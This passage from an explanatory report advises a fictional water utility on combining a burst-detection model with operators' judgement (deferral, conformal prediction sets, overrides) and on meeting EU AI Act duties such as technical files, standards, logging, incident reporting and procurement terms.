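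*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically how overlap between human and AI information affects decisions. It defines overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. When the person ignores this overlap, AI advice always helps if the overlap is low. If it is intermediate, a strong AI improves the person's decisions and a weak one makes them worse. If it is high, either the person or the AI should decide alone. A shift operator who looks only at the pressure and flow curves behind an alarm has a high overlap with the model, so the operator may spot a faulty reading but cannot independently confirm a burst from those curves.

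### Averaging two judgements

Averaging works well when two forecasters estimate the same quantity from similar information and make different errors. If the model's forecast of tomorrow's demand is 5% too high and an engineer's is 3% too low, the average is only 1% too high.

Averaging the model's and the expert's probabilities works badly when each has separate evidence. An alarm alone gives a 15% chance of a burst, and leak noise without an alarm gives 4%. The average is about 10%, but the correct probability given both is 78%. Averaging also dilutes decisive knowledge. If an engineer has seen the valve log and correctly estimates 1%, that estimate should not be moved halfway toward the model's.

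To combine a model's predictions with an operator's judgement, a utility needs records of what each concluded in the same cases, so that it can measure how the two vary together. Amin and colleagues cite a proof that, without this data, no rule for combining them can guarantee a better prediction than each side's own calibrated one, except under restrictive conditions.

### Handing cases to a person

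The simplest way to divide decisions between a model and a person is to use the model's output when its confidence is above a set level and send the other cases to the person. This fails when the model is wrong but its confidence is high, or when the person would do no better than the model.

Learning to defer addresses both problems by training the rule for handing over cases on people's past decisions as well as the model's. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces this use of human decisions to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues. For a case with readings *x*, the rule should hand over if

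$$P(\text{person wrong}\mid x)+c<P(\text{model wrong}\mid x)$$

where *c* is the cost of the person's time, measured against a cost of 1 for a mistake. If engineers handle zones with broken flow meters better than the model does, the rule can learn to send them those zones, however confident the model is.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) compared a learned deferral rule with a simple one that used the model's answer if the model was at least 50% confident and otherwise chose an expert at random. In an image-labelling task with three simulated experts who knew different subjects, the learned rule chose considerably more accurate experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists other variants that add deferral to an already trained model or handle data that change over time, and both would suit a utility.

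The fictitious utility could use deferral to look for the 20 bursts that raise no alarm. Suppose the rule sent an engineer the most suspicious 1% of the 98,822 zone-days without an alarm, and these included half of the missed bursts. The engineer would have about one extra case a day and would find 10 bursts in 988 checks, or about one in 99. Lowering the alarm threshold in the sparsely metered zones gave a similar ratio, with about 80 false alarms for each extra burst. Deferral is the better choice only if these checks take less time than handling an alarm, or if the engineer has evidence that the model lacks.

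The main obstacle is a lack of data. An operator at this utility sees about 13 real bursts a year, too few to show where that operator does better than the model. The utility would have to pool the decisions of all its operators and accept a rule that doesn't fit any of them exactly.

### Giving a set of possible causes

A model can also give the operator several possible causes and leave the choice open. Conformal prediction produces such sets with a guarantee, which Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, write as

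$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

Here *Y* is the true cause, *C(X)* is the set the system gives for the readings *X*, and α is the permitted error rate. With α at 10%, the set contains the true cause at least 90% of the time however poor the model is, but a poor model produces larger sets.

Suppose a second model estimates how likely each cause of an alarm is, and the utility has 99 past alarms with known causes that it did not use for training. The method has three steps:

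1. For each past alarm, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.75.
3. For a new alarm, include every cause with a score of at most 0.75, which means a probability of at least 25%.

If the model assigns a probability of 40% to a burst, 35% to an open hydrant, 20% to a sensor fault and 5% to a valve operation, the set is "burst or hydrant". The operator can then check whether the fire service is using a hydrant in that street.

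In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 600 participants gave 42,500 responses in classification tasks. They were more accurate with conformal sets than with no help or with fixed-size sets, but not consistently faster. The sets could lower people's accuracy on groups of cases where the model performed particularly poorly.

The guarantee holds on average over many alarms, but Hullman and colleagues note that applied researchers occasionally misinterpret it as a measure of uncertainty for an individual case. This mistake could be dangerous for the burst alarm. Only 15% of alarms are real bursts, so a system could leave "burst" out of the set for two-thirds of real bursts and still cover 90% of all alarms. The utility should therefore calculate a separate limit for real bursts, although this takes more data.

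The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new case and the past ones is equally likely. Readings from consecutive hours break this condition, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) shows that the loss of coverage is small if the dependence fades quickly, and identifies distribution shift as the real problem.

A change in the mix of cases can lower the coverage of prediction sets even if the model stays the same. Suppose the sets contain the correct answer for 94% of alarms in well-metered zones and 84% in sparsely metered ones. If 60% of alarms come from the well-metered zones, overall coverage is 90%. If a frost mainly affects the sparsely metered zones and they produce 80% of the alarms, coverage falls to 86%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this effect in general terms.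 If the utility knows the new mix in advance, it can reweight its past cases to match, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends.

Larger shifts can invalidate the guarantee. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied eight supply-chain tasks before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by amounts ranging from less than 1% to more than 70%. Standard shift detectors raised a warning for all eight tasks, but the strength of the warning was almost useless for predicting how far coverage would fall. A utility should therefore keep measuring how often its prediction sets contain the true cause.

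### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, analysing 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks shows both patterns:

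| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as an operator does with an alarm, showed performance losses on average. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

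Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since automated their 2024 analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and evaluate 420 papers with 1,955 results. People and AI together again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35, although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis found no such effect.

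The update covers only generative AI, not simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are probably a better guide for a burst detector. Its researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and its comparisons between task types do not prove what caused the differences.

For the utility, the evidence favours dividing the work between the model and people. No operator can watch the readings from 100 zones all day, so the model should do that. People should do what the model cannot, such as listening to a pipe or calling the fire service, rather than repeat its analysis of the same curves.

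### Testing whether experts add information

An expert can be less accurate than a model and still have information the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this. The test pairs cases that the model cannot tell apart and swaps the expert's two decisions in each pair. If the expert has no extra information, swapping should reduce accuracy as often as improve it.

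They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A simple risk score based on nine characteristics did slightly better than the physicians. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 was the right choice for 60% of patients, against 55% for the physicians' decisions, and caught 98% of those who needed care, against 99% for the physicians.

The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics. In 44 pairs, the physicians had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two needed hospital care. The physicians had admitted the right one in 42 of these pairs, when chance would give about 22. They were clearly using information that the score left out. Replacing them with the score would have lost that information, even though the score was more accurate.

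The test does not work well with hundreds of inputs, but a utility can instead pair alarms with similar model scores. This shows whether operators' judgement adds information to the score, but not where that information comes from. For a year, operators could record their judgement of each alarm while crews checked all of them, so that the utility would learn whether even the alarms operators would have dismissed were real bursts. About 430 alarms would give 215 pairs, of which roughly 55 would contain one real burst and one false alarm.

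*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) shows where expert knowledge can add to model outputs. It compares radiologists with eight algorithms that look for collapsed lungs in X-rays. Overall, neither group was clearly better. But in 148 of the 500 images (29.6%), every algorithm reported a collapse, so the algorithms could not tell these patients apart. On these images, the radiologists did better by a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients in this group but missed 16% of the sick ones.

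Burst alarms are a similar group because the model's output is the same for all of them. An operator with that radiologist's error rates would avoid 428 of the 998 wasted trips but dismiss 29 of the 180 real bursts. This is an improvement only if a missed burst does less harm than about 15 wasted trips.

Utilities can also consider what a model would add to their engineers' knowledge when they buy one. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that people improved more with a model that offered more information they did not already have. Of two equally accurate detectors, the better purchase may be the one that uses readings the engineers cannot easily interpret themselves.

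### When to let staff adjust an output

Staff should be able to lower an alarm's priority when they have strong enough evidence that was not available to the model. How strong it must be depends on how much worse a missed burst is than a wasted trip. If a missed burst does 50 times as much damage, a crew is worth sending whenever the odds of a burst are better than 1 to 50, or about 2%. The logged valve operation lowers the odds to 1 to 111, so the operator can dismiss the alarm. Silence from the acoustic device lowers them only to about 1 to 27, so the crew should still go. If operators treated silence as proof that the pipe was sound, they would dismiss 36 of the 180 real bursts.

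Adjusting a model's output does harm when the adjustment adds no evidence about the event. An operator who has seen three false alarms this week and feels that the fourth must also be false is counting the false-alarm rate twice. Staff may also have legitimate reasons that are unrelated to the event's likelihood. Flint, for example, set aside its model's ranking partly so that every district would see crews at work. A manager may accept the drawbacks of such a choice but should not record it as a correction to the model.

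The software can prevent some of these errors by asking operators for their evidence instead of a revised probability. The operator would enter "leak noise" or "valve closed at 2:50", and the program would apply the ratio the utility had measured for that kind of evidence. It could also store which meters each source relies on and avoid counting both sources when they share a meter. This addresses both mistakes Agarwal and colleagues found, because the operator would not have to decide how much weight the model deserves or whether two sources overlap. The operator would still need the authority to overrule the result, since no list of evidence is complete.

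Adjustments towards more caution need fewer conditions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases where it reported no clot, but in only 84% where it reported one. These figures do not show who was right. If control-room staff behave in the same way, they will question an alarm much more often than the absence of one. An operator who suspects a burst when there is no alarm should therefore be free to send a crew without having to justify the decision first, because a mistake would waste at most one trip.

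## Documenting the system and keeping it compliant in operation

An inspector will expect to find trials with engineers, error counts by zone and records of overrides in a file that follows the Act. From 2 December 2027, the provider of a high-risk model must complete this file before the model goes on the market or into service, and keep it accurate as the network, data and model change. A utility that built its own burst alarm must do this itself.

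### The file, in order

The file starts with the risk management record. Under Article 9, the provider lists the foreseeable risks, the measures against each and the risk that remains. The main entry for the burst alarm is a missed burst in a sparsely metered zone.

The technical documentation is the longest part. Besides the account of the model's logic and oversight measures, Annex IV requires details of the data and tests, a list of the standards applied, a plan for monitoring the model after release, and a description of any changes the provider has planned in advance. If the provider leaves out the planned changes, retraining the model may require a new conformity assessment.

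The instructions for use come next. A utility that buys its model may see little of the technical documentation beyond these instructions unless its contract entitles it to more.

The quality management system in Article 17 concerns the organisation rather than the model. It consists of written procedures for approving designs, running tests, managing data, reporting incidents and dealing with authorities. Its scale should fit the provider's size, and one system can cover all of a provider's models.

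For infrastructure systems, Article 43(2) then requires the provider to carry out the internal assessment in Annex VI, which involves no outside body. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the documentation shows a compliant model, and that the development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. Annex VI does not require the assessor to be independent of the developers, but a utility should still choose someone who is, because otherwise the first independent reader of the file may be an inspector investigating an incident.

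Even when a provider assesses its own system, the system must be able to fail. If the burst alarm's provider had set the limit of 12 misses in 200 bursts, the alarm would have failed, and the provider could not honestly sign the declaration of conformity. It would have to improve the model, or add protection and then justify a new limit and test against it with fresh data.

After a successful assessment, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the model's compliance. It adds the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally, and keeps the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market or into service.

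Finally, the provider registers the model. Most Annex III systems go into an EU database that is largely public, but Article 49(5) requires infrastructure systems to be registered at national level. The Act does not state whether the national register must be public, so residents may have no way to find out that a model is used to monitor their street.

For the burst alarm, the evidence could look like this:

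| Subject | What to put in the file |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The method and the reasons for choosing it; the comparison with the best interpretable model; tests with changed readings; the trial with engineers; a statement that only 15% of alarms are real |
| Bias | How the provider searched; miss rates of 5% in well-metered zones and 17.5% in sparsely metered ones; the remedies considered; the one chosen, with a date |
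| Testing | The operating range; limits with an earlier date than the results; 180 of 200 bursts found, with the confidence interval of 85% to 93%; results for zones and periods held out of training |
| Oversight | The routine for checking an alarm; an independent measurement for each zone; training records; the procedure for suspending the model and monitoring the network without it |

### Harmonised standards

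The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards as technical specifications of legal requirements. European standards bodies develop these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a **presumption of conformity**, which means authorities assume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. Providers may choose not to follow the standards, but must then show compliance by other means.

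Only one of the standards written for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, has reached this point. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) reported in February that the draft had failed its first vote and attracted 1,288 comments. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and announced its publication that month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited the standard in October, and it has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation.

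Its scope is limited. A provider can follow EN 18286 perfectly and still sell a burst alarm that nobody can interpret.

The other standards were unfinished in July, when Luxembourg's standards body listed them (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). Germany has since opened two of the drafts for comment (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026; *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

| Subject | Document | Latest dated step |
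|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German comment period ended 11 November 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German comment period ended 7 October 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent out for comment on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Due at the Commission by 15 June 2026; under development in July |
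| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Due at the Commission by 15 June 2026; under development in July |

The numbering has changed, so a provider should check the title of any draft it consults. In February, part 2 of prEN 18229 covered accuracy and robustness, but by July it covered transparency.

The draft standard on bias appears to be among the furthest behind, although it matters most for unequal service. Its planned scope is usefully wider than a literal reading of Article 10. According to DIN's project notice, *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard will cover bias from design choices as well as from data.

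CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group set up to speed up work on the standards, with the end of 2026 as the target. Publication of the logging standard is now planned for 30 May 2027, six months before the duties begin, and the Commission must still cite it. The start date is fixed, so a late standard will not postpone the duties.

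Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work, because drafts are confidential until the public comment stage. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to ensure more openness.

Until the standards are ready, a provider should base its file on the articles and annexes, use EN 18286 for its procedures, and treat the drafts as a guide to what experts currently expect. The Luxembourg list also includes finished international documents on explainability (ISO/IEC TS 6254), unwanted bias (ISO/IEC TS 12791) and data quality (the ISO/IEC 5259 series). These can support the provider's choice of method, but they create no presumption of conformity. The same applies to ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI, which ETUC notes is not meant to be harmonised under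 the Act. A supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not replace the file.

The sample of the draft logging standard published as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* counts damage to property as harm only if it can injure people's health or interfere with their fundamental rights. The Act's definitions of a safety component and a serious incident both include property without that condition. A risk record based on the draft's definition alone could therefore omit the risk of flooding a warehouse, even though the provider would have to report such a flood if it happened.

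### Logs that can explain a missed burst

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically. The logging draft's examples include changes in sensor readings, alarm states, data quality and the accuracy of predictions. An authority should be able to use the logs to check that the model in operation was the version placed on the market and was running within its intended purpose. The burst alarm therefore has to record its version number and thresholds as well as its alarms.

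The utility should also keep the readings from days without alarms. If it stores data only when an alarm goes off, nobody can later find out why the model missed a burst.

Providers and deployers must both keep logs for at least six months. Where harm is irreversible, the draft would require them to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. Six months would not be enough for a slow leak, for example, which can wash out the ground under a road for years.

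### Watching for a change in the network

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the model's performance throughout its lifetime. Distribution shift is the most important thing to look for in this data.

A rise in false alarms shows up quickly. The burst alarm goes off about 35 times in 30 days. If alarms occurred independently, a month with 50 or more would happen by chance about once in seven years. If the false-alarm rate doubled, the first month would have about a 98% chance of reaching 50. A utility can therefore investigate every such month without wasting much time, although a hard frost may sometimes push the count that high.

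A fall in the detection rate is much harder to see. The utility has about 18 bursts in 90 days, and the model normally misses about two of them. Suppose the utility investigates whenever it counts five or more misses in a quarter. If the miss rate doubled to 20%, only about 28% of quarters would trigger an investigation, even if the utility eventually found every burst the model missed.

The utility should therefore monitor the readings as well as the results. Warning signs include a falling share of working meters, night flows outside the range in the training data, new pipe materials, and too few alarms. Fewer than 20 alarms in 30 days would be very unlikely by chance and could mean that meters have failed. The utility can also test detection directly by opening a few hydrants at agreed times each season.

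### When retraining requires a new assessment

If the network has changed, the provider will usually want to retrain the model. It must then repeat the conformity assessment only if the retraining is a substantial modification. Article 3(23), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the model's purpose.

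The provider can avoid many repeat assessments by planning changes in advance. Its documentation could state that it will retrain the burst alarm every spring on the same kinds of readings, test it against the same limits, and restore the old version if the new one fails. For systems that continue to learn in operation, Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes planned in this way. The definition of "substantial modification" supports the same result for a model that an engineer retrains once a year.

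| Change to the burst alarm | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Yearly retraining as planned, with all limits met | No |
| A lower threshold in sparsely metered zones, within a range the file allows | No |
| The same threshold change without a plan, raising false alarms there from 1% to 3% | Probably, because the stated accuracy no longer holds |
| A faulty meter replaced with an identical one | No, because the model itself is unchanged |
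| A new connection that lets the model close valves | Yes, unless the original assessment covered it, because the purpose has changed |

It is less clear whether the definition covers an unplanned change that only improves the model. The definition refers to compliance being "affected", which could include a change for the better. A cautious provider will reassess the model whenever a figure in the instructions for use is no longer correct.

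The same analysis matters for older models that are exempt until their design changes significantly. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so a utility can use the definition of substantial modification to judge whether an old model keeps its exemption. However, the utility may have no original assessment that planned for any change.

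### When a buyer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a utility that substantially modifies a high-risk model it has bought becomes the model's provider and needs a complete file of its own. Changing an apparently minor setting can be enough. For example, a utility may take on every provider duty if it lowers the threshold in one zone to protect residents in sparsely metered streets, and the supplier's assessment does not allow for different thresholds in different zones.

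The utility should ask the supplier to test a range of thresholds, add that range to the assessment and state it in the instructions for use. The utility can then adjust the threshold within that range and remain a deployer.

If the utility becomes the provider by putting its own name on the product, Article 25 allows the companies to divide the obligations differently by contract, but it doesn't offer this option if the utility becomes the provider by substantially modifying the system. In either case, the former supplier must share documentation and give technical access, and the utility should agree on the practical details with it before changing anything.

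### Reporting a serious incident

The definition of a serious incident covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. It is shortened to 10 days for a death and **two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure**. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

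A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities.

Infrastructure operators may also have to file reports under two other laws. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers disruptions of essential services from any cause, and the network-security directive, NIS 2, covers incidents that affect computer systems and the services that depend on them.

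| Law | Who reports | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Provider | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Designated operator | First notice within 24 hours; detailed report within a month |
| NIS 2 | Essential or important entity | Early warning within 24 hours; notification within 72 hours; final report within a month of that notification |

The reporting duty in the resilience directive starts ten months after a state notifies an operator of its designation. For operators on the first national lists, it should start by mid-June 2027. It does not apply to operators in the digital infrastructure sector, which NIS 2 covers.

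Suppose the burst alarm misses a break overnight, and by morning a road has collapsed, several homes are flooded and a hospital has no water. Under the resilience directive, the hospital's loss of supply very likely requires a notice within 24 hours. NIS 2 would apply if, for example, an attacker had frozen the flow meter. Under the AI Act, the flooding is probably serious harm to property, which must be reported within 15 days. The Act's two-day limit would not apply if the utility restored the supply that afternoon, because the disruption would be reversible. It might apply if contamination had permanently ruined the town's only well.

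The definition covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, and it includes indirect effects. The provider would therefore have a weak case if it argued that a missed burst is not a malfunction, because its instructions state that the model misses one burst in ten.

Article 73(9) reduces the overlap. If the provider of an Annex III system has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. This may help a designated utility that built its own alarm, but it will not help a software firm that the other laws don't cover. The two-day limit may therefore matter more to suppliers than to operators.

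The article does not name the equivalent laws. The resilience directive covers service disruptions, but a burst pipe can flood a house without interrupting anyone's water supply. A utility should ask its authority whether one report is enough, and send both reports until it has an answer.

After an incident, the provider must inform the authorities before starting any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. It should also save an exact copy of the model, its settings and its logs. Engineers may therefore have to wait before correcting the model. In the meantime, the control room can suspend the alarm and monitor the network in another way.

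### Buying a model the supplier will not disclose

A supplier may have good commercial reasons to keep its model secret. The buyer mainly needs enough access to test the model and to find out when it changes. The contract can secure this without disclosing the design:

| What the supplier keeps secret | What the utility should demand instead |
|---|---|
| Code and learned settings | The right to run its own recorded and altered readings through a fixed copy of the model, before purchase and after every update |
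| Training data | A description of the networks, seasons, pipe materials and sensor densities covered, with error rates for zones like its own |
| How the software produces explanations | The ability to rerun explanations, and a written statement of what they do and do not allow an operator to conclude |
| Technical documentation | Review by an independent expert bound to confidentiality, and a copy held by a third party in case the supplier closes |
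| Plans for updates | Advance notice, test results, and the right to refuse an update or return to the old version |

The contract should also give the utility its logs in a format it can read, state which settings it may adjust, and allow it to suspend the model without penalty. It should require each side to report a suspected serious incident to the other within hours, because the two-day period can start when either side becomes aware of it. The supplier should hand over the signed declaration of conformity and proof of registration before the model goes live.

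Testing access is the most important of these terms. Without it, the utility cannot check the supplier's error rates or explanations, or tell whether an update has made some districts worse off. If a supplier refuses even supervised tests, the utility should not rely on its model for safety. Utilities that buy through public tenders should put these terms in the tender documents, because EU procurement law restricts major changes to a contract after the award.

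Market surveillance authorities have stronger powers than any buyer and, under strict conditions, can even demand the source code. Trade secrets limit what the authorities may disclose to others, but a provider must still have a technical file.

### Does the paperwork cost more than the model is worth?

Eurelectric has warned that the documentation duties could force companies to shut down useful algorithms. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs per system for certain high-risk systems. It is unclear how well this second-hand figure applies to infrastructure.

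If the estimate is roughly right, the burst alarm easily justifies the cost of compliance. Spread over five years, the cost is €4,770 to €8,080 a year. The alarm finds about 66 bursts a year, so compliance would cost about €70 to €120 per burst found, far less than the damage from a flooded street. A supplier with 20 customers could recover the cost by charging each about €1,200 to €2,000 in total.

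Eurelectric's warning is more convincing for small models that a company builds for itself. An in-house tool that saves €4,000 a year would not recover even the lower cost estimate within five years. If such a tool is a safety component, its owner may well switch it off, which could make the network less safe.

The 2026 amendment weakens the warning but does not refute it. In recital 2, the EU's legislators accept that the delays which led to the postponement had created "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". But most demand forecasts need no file under the narrower definition of a safety component, and models already in service are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

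This exemption gives operators that want to avoid the paperwork a reason to keep an old model unchanged while the network around it changes. For infrastructure, the Act may be more likely to lead to outdated models than to widespread shutdowns.

The amendment also extends relief for small and medium-sized enterprises, such as simplified technical documentation, to somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps. However, the EU definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise generally excludes companies in which public bodies control 25% or more of the capital or votes. A town's water company may therefore not qualify, even if it has few staff.

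### Fines

A provider or deployer that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to **€15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover**, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit only for companies with turnover above €500 million. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The best-known maximum, €35 million or 7%, applies to prohibited practices, which rarely concern infrastructure.

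For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A qualifying software firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000 for breaching its high-risk duties, whereas a publicly owned utility of the same size could in theory be fined up to €15 million. When setting a fine, authorities must consider factors such as the seriousness of the breach, whether it was negligent, and what the company did to reduce the harm. Each member state decides whether and how far its public authorities can be fined, so the risk to a municipal water department depends on national law.
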